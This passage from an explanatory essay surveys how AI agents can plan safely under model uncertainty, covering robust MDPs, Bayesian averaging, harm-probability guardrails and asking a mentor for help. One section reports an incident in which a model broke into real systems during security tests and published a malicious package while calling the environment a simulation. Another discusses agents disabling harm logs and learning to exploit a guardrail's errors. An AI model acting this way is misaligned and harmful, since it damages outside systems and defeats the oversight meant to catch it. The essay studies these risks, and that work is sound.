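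A compromise is to let a few shared factors determine the probabilities in many states. For example, the amount of rain might affect every bridge. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity* (2022) proposes such a model, in which the adversary picks the factors and the transition probabilities follow from them. This rules out many combinations of worst cases that could not occur together.

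*Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2025) shows more recently that this approach has limits. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a type of set to be tractable, and only s-rectangular sets meet it in full generality. Other types, including the factor model, are tractable only if the immediate reward does not depend on the next state, and they are then equivalent to rectangular models. The designer of a robust planner must therefore accept some exaggeration, settle for an approximate answer, or keep the problem small enough to search.

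### An agent that departs from its own plan

Planning backwards also assumes that the agent will later want to carry out the plan it makes now. Economists call this property *dynamic consistency*. In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) prove that a maxmin agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of distributions is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule.

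They illustrate the problem with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Suppose the agent thinks there could be anywhere from 15 to 45 blue balls. Somebody draws a ball, and the agent can bet that it is "red or green" or that it is "blue or green". Either bet pays 1 if it wins.

The agent knows that 60 of the 90 balls are blue or green, so that bet is worth exactly 2/3. The bet on red or green is worth only 1/2 in the worst case, when 45 balls are blue. The agent therefore plans to bet on blue or green.

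Before the bet becomes final, the agent learns whether the ball is green. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the bet on red or green wins only if the ball is red, which has a probability of at least 30/75, or 0.4. The bet on blue or green wins only if the ball is blue, which could have a probability as low as 15/45, or about 0.33. So the agent switches to red or green. Whatever it learns, it ends up thinking that red or green is at least as good a bet, although it preferred blue or green at the start.

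The switch leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. At the start, it values the bet it ends up with at 1/2, and the bet it would have kept without the report at 2/3. If it foresees the switch and can't prevent it, it will give up as much as 1/6 to avoid hearing the report. A Bayesian agent with a single prior never does this, because free information can't lower the expected value of its best plan.

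Enlarging the set until it is rectangular stops the agent from changing its mind, because the bet on blue or green then has a worst-case value of 4/9 from the start, below the 1/2 for red or green. But the value of 4/9 comes from an urn with 50 red, 25 blue and 15 green balls, and the agent knows that exactly 30 are red. It can keep to its plan only by planning for an urn that it knows is impossible, much as the rectangular planner did with its ten damaged bridges.

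Epstein and Schneider defend the larger set by distinguishing the distributions an agent believes possible from the set it uses to make decisions. The second set also reflects how the agent plans. They consider rectangular sets natural in many economic models, where beliefs concern what may happen in the next period, but accept that dynamic consistency is a problem for the urn. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent learns and when. If the agent were told whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular.

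An agent can also keep the original set and commit to the plan it made at the start. It would then hear the report, ignore it and keep the bet worth 2/3. Free information can't hurt this agent, since one of its options is to plan to ignore what it hears. A pessimistic agent therefore refuses information because it makes a new plan at each step. To stay committed, the agent must give weight to outcomes that can no longer happen. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory for agents whose candidates may all be wrong, builds this into its update rule.

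The *smooth ambiguity* rule is less extreme than planning for the worst candidate. It averages over the candidates but gives extra weight to those in which a policy does badly. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) finds that this rule also needs a condition similar to rectangularity if the agent is to follow its plans and ignore outcomes that can no longer happen.

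### Is the worst case the right case?

A Bayesian's main objection is that the maxmin rule ignores how probable each candidate is once it is in the set. The agent can exclude very improbable candidates, but then its choice may depend entirely on the cutoff. The earlier candidates X, Y and Z have posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. If a shortcut is worth 0.9 in X and Y and 0 in Z, and the long way round is worth 0.5 in all three, the agent takes the shortcut when Cohen and Hutter's cutoff β is 0.97, which excludes Z from the plausible set, but goes the long way round when β is 0.99, which includes Z. The shortcut's expected value is 0.882 in both cases.

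A defender can reply that the cutoff reflects how much risk the designers accept, and that the Bayesian's choice of prior is also debatable. The Bayesian can answer that an agent can be cautious without a cutoff if its designers make the loss large enough. If the shortcut is worth −50 in candidate Z, its expected value is −0.118, and a Bayesian agent avoids it too. But that result assumes Z has a probability of 0.02, and with a probability of 0.0002 the expected value would be 0.89. The case for the maxmin rule is therefore strongest when a candidate could be disastrous and nobody can estimate its probability even roughly. When the probabilities are well founded, the rule ignores useful information.

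The best-known experimental evidence against extreme pessimism concerns a somewhat different rule. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes an algorithm that rates each action by the worst result that action has ever produced. Gaskett tested it in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff, where chance affected the results of the agent's moves, and concluded that such pessimism could do more harm than good. Gaskett also tried a milder version that assumes the agent's next action will be partly the best one available and partly the worst. With equal weights, this version was about as pessimistic as the original, but it reached the goal in some cases, which the original didn't.

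Gaskett's agent planned for the worst outcome, whereas an agent solving a robust MDP plans for the worst candidate model. If every candidate gives a 1% chance of slipping at each step, the robust agent plans with that 1%, while Gaskett's agent treats slipping as certain once it has slipped. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against planning for the worst candidate. However, the two rules become similar if the set includes a candidate in which every slip is certain. García and Fernández also report the same general complaint about worst-case criteria, that severe but extremely rare events determine the whole plan.

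Cohen and Hutter raise the opposite worry, that a robust MDP may not be cautious enough. The method assumes that the agent knows the approximate transition probabilities in every state. To learn them, the agent would have to explore everywhere and observe every failure that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

Iyengar's sets can rule out a fall just because none has been observed. After five falls in 100 crossings, the robot planned for a fall probability of 9.8%. If it has crossed 100 times without falling, the observed frequency of falls is zero, and any distribution that gives a fall a positive probability has an infinite KL divergence from the observed frequencies. The 95% set then contains no distribution in which the robot can fall, so the robot plans as if the bridge were perfectly safe. A set based on total variation distance would allow for a fall. But if it allowed a 5% chance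 of one, it would also allow a 5% chance of landing in the worst state on the map after any action, including actions the robot has taken safely for years.

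## Can a Bayesian agent see a danger that its average prediction hides?

An agent can keep all its candidate models and weight each one by its posterior probability, instead of planning for the worst one. An improbable model then has little influence on the plan, and that may be too little if it predicts a disaster.

### Beliefs as part of the state

The full Bayesian method is to plan in a *Bayes-adaptive MDP*. In an ordinary MDP, the robot's state might be its position on the map. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the state is that position together with the robot's posterior over the candidates. If b(i) is the posterior probability of candidate i, the value of being in state s with beliefs b is

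V(s, b) = max over a of Σᵢ b(i) Σ pᵢ(s′ | s, a) [(1 − γ) r + γ V(s′, b′)].

The inner sum runs over the possible next states s′, pᵢ gives their probabilities under candidate i, r is the reward, and b′ is the posterior after the robot sees s′. Because the formula includes b′, an action can be worth taking for the information it gives the robot, even if it earns no immediate reward.

Suppose the robot at the two old bridges gives each candidate a probability of 1/2, so crossing either bridge is worth 1/2 on average, against 0.6 for the ferry. It can first throw stones at the north bridge, and each stone makes the bridge creak with a probability of 0.3 if it is sound and 0.6 if it is rotten. The probability that the north bridge is sound falls to 0.33 after one creak and rises to 0.64 after one silence. If the robot throws one stone and then crosses the bridge more likely to be sound, it succeeds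 65% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the one-step delay lowers the value to 0.64, which is still better than the ferry. The robot does better if it keeps throwing until one candidate's probability reaches 90%. This takes about ten stones on average, and the policy is worth about 0.8.

*A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) calls the Bayes-adaptive approach more balanced and practical than planning for extreme cases, since it uses the whole posterior and adapts as the agent learns. The main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Each possible sequence of observations can lead to a different posterior, so the number of states grows quickly with the length of the plan.

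Accounting for the value of information doesn't help much when the only informative actions are dangerous. In Kosoy's trap, the harmless action c and the gamble on action a are both worth 1/2 on average, so a Bayes-adaptive planner is indifferent between them. If c gave a reward of 0.49 instead of 0.5, the planner would choose the gamble.

### What the average leaves out

A *guardrail* is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm is above a limit. Take the earlier candidates X, Y and Z, with posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and suppose they give some action harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.9. The average is

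0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.0197.

The action passes if the limit on the probability of harm is 0.05. A guardrail that uses the highest harm probability in the plausible set gets 0.01 if the set contains only X and Y, and 0.9 if it also contains Z. Under the same limit, the action passes with a cutoff α of 0.05, which excludes Z, and fails with an α of 0.02, which includes it.

The average includes the danger in Z, which contributes 0.018 of the 0.0197. But it doesn't show that the candidates disagree about this action. The average would be the same for an action to which all three candidates give a harm probability of 0.0197.

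| Situation | Disputed action | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm in one attempt | 0.0197 | 0.0197 |
| Chance of harm if the robot first phones someone who knows the right candidate | 0.0017 | 0.0197 |
| Chance of at least one harm in 100 attempts | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Chance that most of 1,000 robots come to harm at once | 0.02 | Almost 0 |

The phone call lets the robot drop the disputed action if Z is true, which removes most of the risk. The call doesn't reduce the risk of the agreed action, which is pure chance. Repeating the disputed action is also less dangerous than it looks, because Z is probably false and the other candidates give a low risk every time. For a fleet of robots, the expected number of accidents is about 20 with either action, but only the disputed action could destroy most of the fleet at once.

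Unlike a guardrail that receives only the average prediction, a Bayes-adaptive planner can take all of this into account, because it keeps the whole posterior and can treat the phone call as an action.

### The case for the plain average

If the posterior is right, 0.0197 is the agent's chance of doing harm. When the agent has a single attempt and no one to ask, someone who accepts the agreed action but rejects the disputed one needs a reason other than the chance of harm. Designers who think 2% is too much can lower the limit to 0.01, which blocks both actions, or assign a larger loss to the harm, as with the shortcut that was worth −50 in candidate Z. Another advantage of the average is that it changes gradually as evidence comes in.

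The weak point is the posterior. In the example, the average reaches the limit of 0.05 when Z's probability is about 5.4%, so the decision depends on whether Z should be given a probability of 2% or 6%. For a kind of accident that has never happened, people may have no good way to tell. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys a large body of work on beliefs that no Bayesian prior can express. Several rules from this field and from finance keep the posterior but give more weight to the candidates in which things go badly.

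### Between the average and the worst case

*Conditional value at risk* is the average outcome over the worst cases that make up a chosen share of the probability. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies it to the posterior over MDPs by averaging a policy's expected return over the MDPs where that return is lowest.

For the disputed action, the worst 10% of the posterior consists of Z, with posterior probability 0.02, and Y, with 0.08. The average harm probability over these two is (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.01)/0.10, or about 0.19, so the action fails the limit of 0.05. Averaging over only the worst 2% gives Z's harm probability of 0.9, while averaging over the whole posterior gives 0.0197. The action fails if the designers choose any share below about 38%.

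This rule has no sharp cutoff. If Z's posterior falls from 0.02 to 0.01, with X gaining the difference, the estimate for the worst 10% falls from 0.19 to 0.10. With α = 0.02, the same change removes Z from the plausible set, and that method's estimate drops from 0.9 to 0.01.

Applying conditional value at risk to the posterior guards against a wrong model but ignores bad luck. It gives the agreed action 0.0197 at every share, because no candidate is worse than another for that action. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) instead applies the measure to the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP and shows that the resulting policy is averse to both risks. In a single attempt, the worst 10% of outcomes includes every harmful one, so the disputed and agreed actions both score 0.197. The paper recasts the planning problem as a two-player game and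 solves it approximately with a tree search.

The smooth ambiguity rule, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) introduced in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, works in a similar way. The agent works out a policy's value Vᵢ in each candidate, applies an increasing function φ, and takes the average:

Σᵢ b(i) φ(Vᵢ).

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens out as values rise, a loss in a bad candidate model counts for more than an equal gain in a good one. The posterior b describes what the agent is unsure about, and φ describes how much it dislikes being unsure, so designers can change either one without changing the other.

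In the earlier example, the shortcut is worth 0.9 in X and Y and 0 in Z, while the long way round is worth 0.5 in all three. One possible φ is −e^(−kv), where a larger k means more aversion. With k = 1, the agent values the shortcut as much as a guaranteed 0.87. This figure falls to 0.70 with k = 5 and to 0.39 with k = 10, which is below the long way's 0.5, so the agent takes the long way. As k grows without limit, the figure approaches 0, the shortcut's value in the worst candidate. Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin expected utility as this limiting case.

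If Z's probability falls to 0.0002, the agent with k = 10 values the shortcut at 0.80 and takes it, but a maxmin agent that kept Z in its set would still go the long way.

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later derived the smooth rule from axioms about preferences. They focus particularly on a decision maker who believes that enough data would reveal the true model.

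Both rules need someone to choose a number, the share or k, and neither comes with a promise about the true probability of harm.

### A guardrail with a proof

Bengio and colleagues look for an estimate that is at least as high as the true probability of harm, without knowing which candidate model is true. They compare the candidates to a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, a vote can approve a harmful action, but the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is never below the true one. Real candidates are not equally plausible, so the guardrail must also use their posterior probabilities. Harm can be any yes-or-no event to which each candidate assigns a probability.

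One of their bounds applies when the observations are independent draws from a single distribution. The guardrail finds the candidate with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, then uses that candidate's harm probability. The products for X, Y and Z are 0.0009, 0.0008 and 0.018, so the guardrail uses Z's harm probability of 0.9 and blocks the action. It would keep blocking the action until Z's posterior fell to about 0.1%.

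If the true candidate has a positive prior and no two candidates make identical predictions, the true candidate's posterior approaches 1 and eventually stays the highest. After that, another candidate can have a larger product of posterior and harm probability only if it gives a higher probability of harm, so the guardrail's estimate is at least the true probability of harm.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. If the robot had already ruled out Z, the guardrail would pick X and estimate the risk at 0.001, which would be ten times too low if Y were true.

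Bengio and colleagues also prove bounds that don't assume independence. The simpler one divides the largest product by δ times the true candidate's prior, and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the largest product is 0.018, δ is 0.05 and the prior is 0.1, the bound is 0.018/0.005 = 3.6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The better bound is the highest harm probability given by any candidate in the plausible set. With the same numbers, α must be below 0.005 to keep the true candidate in the set with 95% probability, so the set includes Z and the bound is 0.9. As long as the true candidate stays in the set, the bound holds for every action at every step. But the set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

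### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms. There are 10 arms, and each has a random string of ten zeros and ones that the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both its string and a hidden string have a 1, and each reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent has 1,024 candidates, one for each possible hidden string, and starts by giving them equal probability.

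If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the best arm's average reward, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. The agent picks arms at random but favours those with a higher expected reward. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail blocks all ten arms.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and varied the limit on the probability of harm. For comparison, one guardrail cheated by using the true probability.

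| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True harm probability | Near zero with a low limit, many with a limit of 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | Zero with a low limit, many with a higher one | Generally lower than with the true probability |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocks almost everything |
| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes lower and sometimes higher |
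| Plausible set, α near 1 | Many | Higher up to a point, but early deaths reduce it when the limit is 0.1 |
| Largest product | Few, as with a low α | Low, as with a low α |

Even the guardrail that used the true model of the environment allowed many deaths when the limit was 0.1, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each together carry a 93% chance of an explosion.

The cautious guardrails did not clearly beat the plain average. With a low α, they prevented deaths mostly by stopping the agent from doing anything, and with a middling α they did about as well as the average. But the test favoured the average, because the hidden strings came from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. The plausible set should help most when the prior is wrong, which this experiment did not test.

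The guarantee also covers only a small range of α. Each hidden string has a prior of 1/1024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate run, the agent picked arms at random with no guardrail and no deaths. With larger α, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guaranteed, but the overestimates came mostly from less dangerous arms, where they matter least. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

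Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. Some simple candidate models may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and the bounds don't limit how much this reduces the agent's performance. A learned guardrail would also make errors, and the agent that proposes the actions might learn to find them.

### Harm and recorded harm

A guardrail learns about past harm from a record, such as an accident log. Two candidates can therefore agree about everything except what "harm" means. In one, it means that an accident happened, and in the other, that the log shows an accident. As long as the log is accurate, both predict the same entries, so the odds between them stay at their prior value however much data the guardrail collects.

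The candidate models disagree about an action that disables the log and then causes an accident. Suppose the first model has a posterior of 0.04 and predicts harm with probability 0.9, while the second has a posterior of 0.96 and predicts no harm. The weighted average is 0.036, which is below a limit of 0.05, so the action is allowed. Afterwards the log shows no accident, as the second model predicted, and this evidence counts against the first model even though it was right.

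With the plausible set and an α of 0.02, the guardrail would use the first candidate's 0.9 and block the action. Bengio and colleagues show that for a small enough α, both candidates very probably stay in the set until the log first fails. The guardrail can therefore try to prevent the first case of tampering, if the true candidate classifies tampering as harm. This guarantee no longer holds after the log has failed once.

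### From the bound to a working guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) later proposed using a "Scientist AI", which makes predictions and does not pursue goals of its own, as such a guardrail for other AI systems. It would block an action if the probability of harm crossed a threshold, or if harm was plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety rules. The second test uses the worst case across those interpretations. The guardrail could also reject questions whose premise is extremely improbable, because its estimates for them are unreliable.

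*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test, which compares acting with abstaining. The guardrail withholds an output if it would raise the log odds of harm by more than a set amount. For example, if the risk is 0.001 when the system abstains and 0.0197 when it acts, acting multiplies the odds of harm by about 20, which raises the log odds by 3 nats. Both risks are posterior averages, so a candidate like Z again counts only in proportion to its probability.

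The theorem in the 2026 paper concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor which underestimates harm in a coordinated way. It shows that the probability of this is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and the second is how much training can increase that share. The researchers argue that both are small if training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its predictions. They explicitly leave open whether the posterior has enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, so the theorem doesn't show whether averaging is safe. LawZero, the organisation behind the project, expects to use the system to evaluate and block the actions of other AI systems.

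Comparing an action with abstaining makes sense only if the agent can abstain. Liaw and Plaut (2026) study this choice for an agent without a mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round, the agent either abstains and gets a reward of 0 or commits to a policy it already has, which could do irreparable damage.

### Simulation or reality

All these rules start from a posterior, so they can fail if the agent misreads its evidence. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. A model in this situation has to consider two hypotheses, that the systems it can reach are simulated and that they are real.

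One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model generally called the environment a simulation. Anthropic later showed the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of it. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

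The researchers also reran parts of the incident and questioned the model. At one point, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Stronger hints made it more likely to write that the environment might be real, but did not significantly change what it did. When told plainly that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

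Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness, but is cautious about saying what the model believed. The model's answers contradicted each other and varied with the wording of the question. Tools for reading its internal state gave only weak evidence that it was less sure than it said. The investigation found no single root cause in its training.

The model's percentages are not a Bayesian posterior, but the same numbers would cause trouble for a Bayesian agent. Suppose the agent assigns a 5% probability to being on the real internet, where the action is certain to do harm, and the action is harmless otherwise. The average probability of harm is then exactly at a limit of 0.05, while a plausible set with α = 0.02 includes the real internet and blocks the action. If the agent lowers the 5% to 1% without any new evidence, the average falls well below the limit and the plausible set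 no longer includes the real internet, so neither guardrail blocks the action.

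## When should an agent ask for help, and how often must it ask?

An agent that can't test its models safely can still learn which one is right by handing control to a mentor who knows more, then observing the mentor's choice and the result. Some researchers give the agent a fixed rule for when to ask, then prove limits on how much it loses and how often it asks.

### Checking an action against every candidate

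Kosoy calls this approach *delegative reinforcement learning*. The agent has a finite list of N candidates, all equally probable at the start. Each candidate covers the mentor as well as the environment, so it gives a probability for every action the mentor might take in every state. The agent then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, it picks a candidate at random according to the posterior probabilities and plans to follow that candidate's best policy.
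2. Before each action, it checks the action against every surviving candidate. If any of them predicts that the mentor would never take that action in that state, the agent hands over.
3. It updates its posterior on the result and, after a handover, on the mentor's choice.
4. It drops every candidate whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the candidate the agent was following drops out before the interval ends, the agent takes any action that passes the check. If no action passes, it hands over control.

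Suppose the delivery robot has to cross the river at the two old bridges every day. Only the north bridge is sound in candidate A, and only the south bridge in candidate B. Both candidates predict that the mentor will cross the sound bridge one day in ten, take the ferry on the other days and never use the rotten bridge. If the robot picks candidate A, it plans to cross the north bridge. Candidate B predicts that the mentor would never do that, so the robot hands over to the mentor. Usually the mentor takes the ferry, and the robot learns nothing. After ten handovers on average, the mentor crosses the north bridge, which refutes candidate B. From then on the robot uses the bridge every day, so it does better than the mentor, who still mostly takes the ferry.

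The number of handovers is limited because each one reduces the agent's uncertainty on average. The robot starts with ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of uncertainty about which candidate is right, and each handover removes 0.069 nats on average. In general, the candidate the agent is following has a probability of at least η, and it gives the mentor a probability of at least ε of taking the planned action. At least one other candidate, also with a probability of at least η, rules that action out. The mentor's choice therefore provides at least order ηε nats of information. The agent has at most ln N nats to learn, so the expected number of handovers is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

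The agent's losses when it acts alone are limited for a similar reason. It loses reward by following the wrong candidate only if the candidates predict different rewards, and then the rewards it receives are evidence about which candidate is right.

Dropping improbable candidates lets the agent take calculated risks. Without this step, a candidate with a probability of one in a billion could still force a handover. But the agent may also drop the true candidate and then enter a trap without asking for help. The probability of dropping it is at most η(N − 1), which is 0.9% for ten candidates and η = 0.001.

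### What the mentor has to know

Kosoy's theorem requires the mentor to be *ε-sane*. A sane mentor never takes an action that lowers the value the agent can obtain in the long run, so it never enters a trap. In every state, it also has a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

The requirement that the mentor sometimes act well is weak. On a row of slot machines, where no choice does lasting harm, a mentor who picks machines at random counts as sane. An agent that always deferred to this mentor would lose the same share of reward forever, so the agent has to do more than copy the mentor.

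Never entering a trap is much harder. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of the theory, assumes a mentor who can already avoid any catastrophe, which it concedes is unrealistic for people. Suppose the river is rising and could sweep the robot away on any day until someone opens a sluice. Each day of delay risks a permanent loss, so only a mentor who opens the sluice at once counts as sane. The paper does allow for "corrupt" states, where neither the mentor nor the reward signal is reliable, provided the mentor never leads the agent into one.

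The check in step 2 also looks for a probability of exactly zero. If a candidate gives the mentor a one in a billion chance of stepping onto a rotten bridge by accident, the robot's plan to cross that bridge passes the check. The theorem excludes such candidates by assuming the mentor is sane in all of them. A practical version would need a small threshold instead of zero, and the mentor's slips would have to be much rarer than its best actions.

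The theorem covers only MDPs with a finite number of states, and in some environments a sane mentor isn't enough. Suppose the robot puts one spare part into a store each day before a long expedition. In candidate A only type 1 parts will be useful, and in candidate B only type 2. A mentor who picks a type at random each day does no serious harm with any one choice. But the mentor behaves the same way in both candidates, and the robot finds out which type it needed only after it has set off with a store that is half useless.

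### The price in rewards and questions

An agent with discount factor γ gives most weight to the next H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, its *horizon*. Kosoy proves that the total regret over this horizon grows at most as H^(3/4), and that the number of handovers grows as H^(1/4), with high probability when H is large enough.

Ignoring constants, an agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps loses about 1,000 rewards, or 10% of the total, and hands over control about 10 times. With a horizon of 100 million steps, it loses about a million rewards, or 1% of the total, and hands over control about 100 times.

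These rates come from tradeoffs in choosing T and η. A longer interval T reduces the loss from switching between plans, but keeps the agent on a wrong plan for longer. A lower η makes the agent less likely to discard the true model, but causes more handovers. Kosoy lets both T and 1/η grow as α^(−1/4).

The constants are large. Both bounds grow roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of candidates, so doubling N nearly triples them. The horizon must then be about 64 times as long to bring the bound on loss per step back to its previous level. Suppose there are three actions, the mentor takes the best one at least a tenth of the time, and the constants that depend on neither of these numbers are all 1. The regret bound then falls below the largest possible loss once the horizon exceeds about 600 steps with two candidates, 30 million with ten, and 60 trillion with a hundred.

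Much of this growth comes from requiring a guarantee for each candidate separately. If the regret is averaged over equally likely candidates, the bound grows only as √N. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions.

### When an agent can never stop asking

Kosoy's agent needs a short list of candidates that includes the truth. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent without such a list. At each step, the agent faces a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor for help. Each action a has probability μ(x, a) of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes these probabilities, and its only feedback is the action the mentor takes when asked. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's.

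The agent needs some way to apply an answer to new situations, so the paper assumes *local generalization*. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Using the mentor's action from a similar situation is therefore almost as safe as using the right one. With L = 1 and a distance of 0.001, it adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

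Even so, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that an agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero, even if the mentor never would cause one. Suppose a robot crosses a million patches of ground, each with a softness between 0 and 1, and can go left or right on each patch. Divide the range of softness into 10,000 sections. In each section, a coin toss has decided which direction is safe. In the other direction, the chance of catastrophe rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. This example satisfies local generalization with L = 1.

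An answer about one section gives no information about the others. If the robot asks 1,000 times, it still has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong about half the time, and each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. After a million patches, its chance of having avoided a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

In the proof, the number of sections lies between the number of questions and the number of steps. It must be too large for the robot to ask about every section, but small enough that the risks of wrong guesses add up. With a million sections, local generalization would make each wrong guess carry so little risk that the robot would survive with a probability of at least 0.6. The result holds even if the agent knows from the start what L is and every situation it will face.

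### Learning what the mentor would do

The robot fails because the mentor's policy follows no pattern it could learn. Learning theorists measure how flexible a class of policies is by its *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. For a choice between two actions, this is the largest number of situations in which policies from the class can produce every possible combination of choices. If the mentor crosses a bridge whenever the load is below some fixed limit, the dimension is 1, because no limit allows a heavy load and forbids a lighter one. In the example with patches of ground, the dimension is 10,000, and it increases without bound as the number of steps grows.

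Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero if the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's policy and has a finite VC dimension. Situations must also be *smooth*, meaning that no small group of them comes up far more often than under a uniform distribution. Otherwise, an adversary could always choose a load between the heaviest one known to be safe and the lightest one known to be unsafe. Situations don't have to be smooth if the class also has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits the number of mistakes an adversary can force.

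The algorithm combines Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, with a rule for asking about unfamiliar situations. Hedge gives each possible policy a weight and picks among them in proportion to the weights. The agent asks the mentor at random steps and lowers the weight of policies that predicted the wrong action. It also asks when a situation is far from every earlier one where it asked and the mentor chose the action the agent now plans to take.

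The Hedge algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. The agent needs both, because a few dozen mistakes would be too many if any of them could be fatal, and a million mistakes that each add 0.001 to the risk would also be fatal.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards

That result covers only survival. It left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards in an MDP where some actions are irreversible and it gets only one attempt. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that it can, even with infinitely many states. Their proof uses three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. The figures below are for an agent that acts for a million steps, with L equal to 1 and each state described by one number. They leave out constants and logarithms.

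The first reduction starts with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step. The new agent asks at random on only about 32,000 steps and learns only from those answers. This multiplies the number of mistakes by at most the number of steps per question, which is 32.

The second adds the rule for unfamiliar states, with a distance threshold of 0.001. Each remaining mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so 32 mistakes add at most 0.032.

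The third doesn't change the algorithm. The agent never observes how harmful its actions are, so the bound of 0.03 holds for every measure of harm that satisfies local generalization. One such measure is how much an action changes the chance of reaching a given set of states. The agent therefore visits states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor would, and loses at most about 0.03 of the reward per step, or 32,000 rewards in total.

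When n numbers describe each state, the regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This growth is always slower than T, but only slightly slower when n is large.

| Numbers describing a state | Share of a million steps with a question | Steps needed before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The agent needs earlier answers near almost every state it might visit. Halving the distance between answers doubles the number needed if the states vary along one dimension, and multiplies it by about a thousand if they vary along ten. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a record of the mentor's past behaviour could considerably reduce the number of questions. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation.

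Over a million steps in one dimension, Plaut and colleagues' agent and Kosoy's both lose about 32,000 rewards, again ignoring constants. The first asks for help about 32,000 times, and Kosoy's about 32 times. Kosoy's agent can ask less because it has a finite list of candidates, so one answer can determine what to do in many states, however far apart they are. Kosoy measures regret against the best policy, while Plaut and colleagues measure it against the mentor. If the mentor always takes the slow ferry, their agent may learn only to take the ferry.

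### Where each trigger fails

Checking whether candidates disagree and checking how far a situation is from past experience can miss different dangers. Suppose the robot finds the ferry low in the water. Its two candidates disagree about the bridges, but both predict that the ferry will work and that the mentor would board it. Boarding passes Kosoy's check, so the robot boards without asking. An agent that measured distance from experience would ask if its measure included the waterline, because the mentor has never boarded a ferry that low in the water.

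Suppose a bridge looks the same as yesterday except for one missing bolt. A robot that compares camera images would cross, because the distance between them is tiny. A robot whose candidate models disagree about whether the bolt matters would ask. Relying on distance can also cause needless questions, for example when somebody has repainted the bridge and the colour doesn't matter in any of the models.

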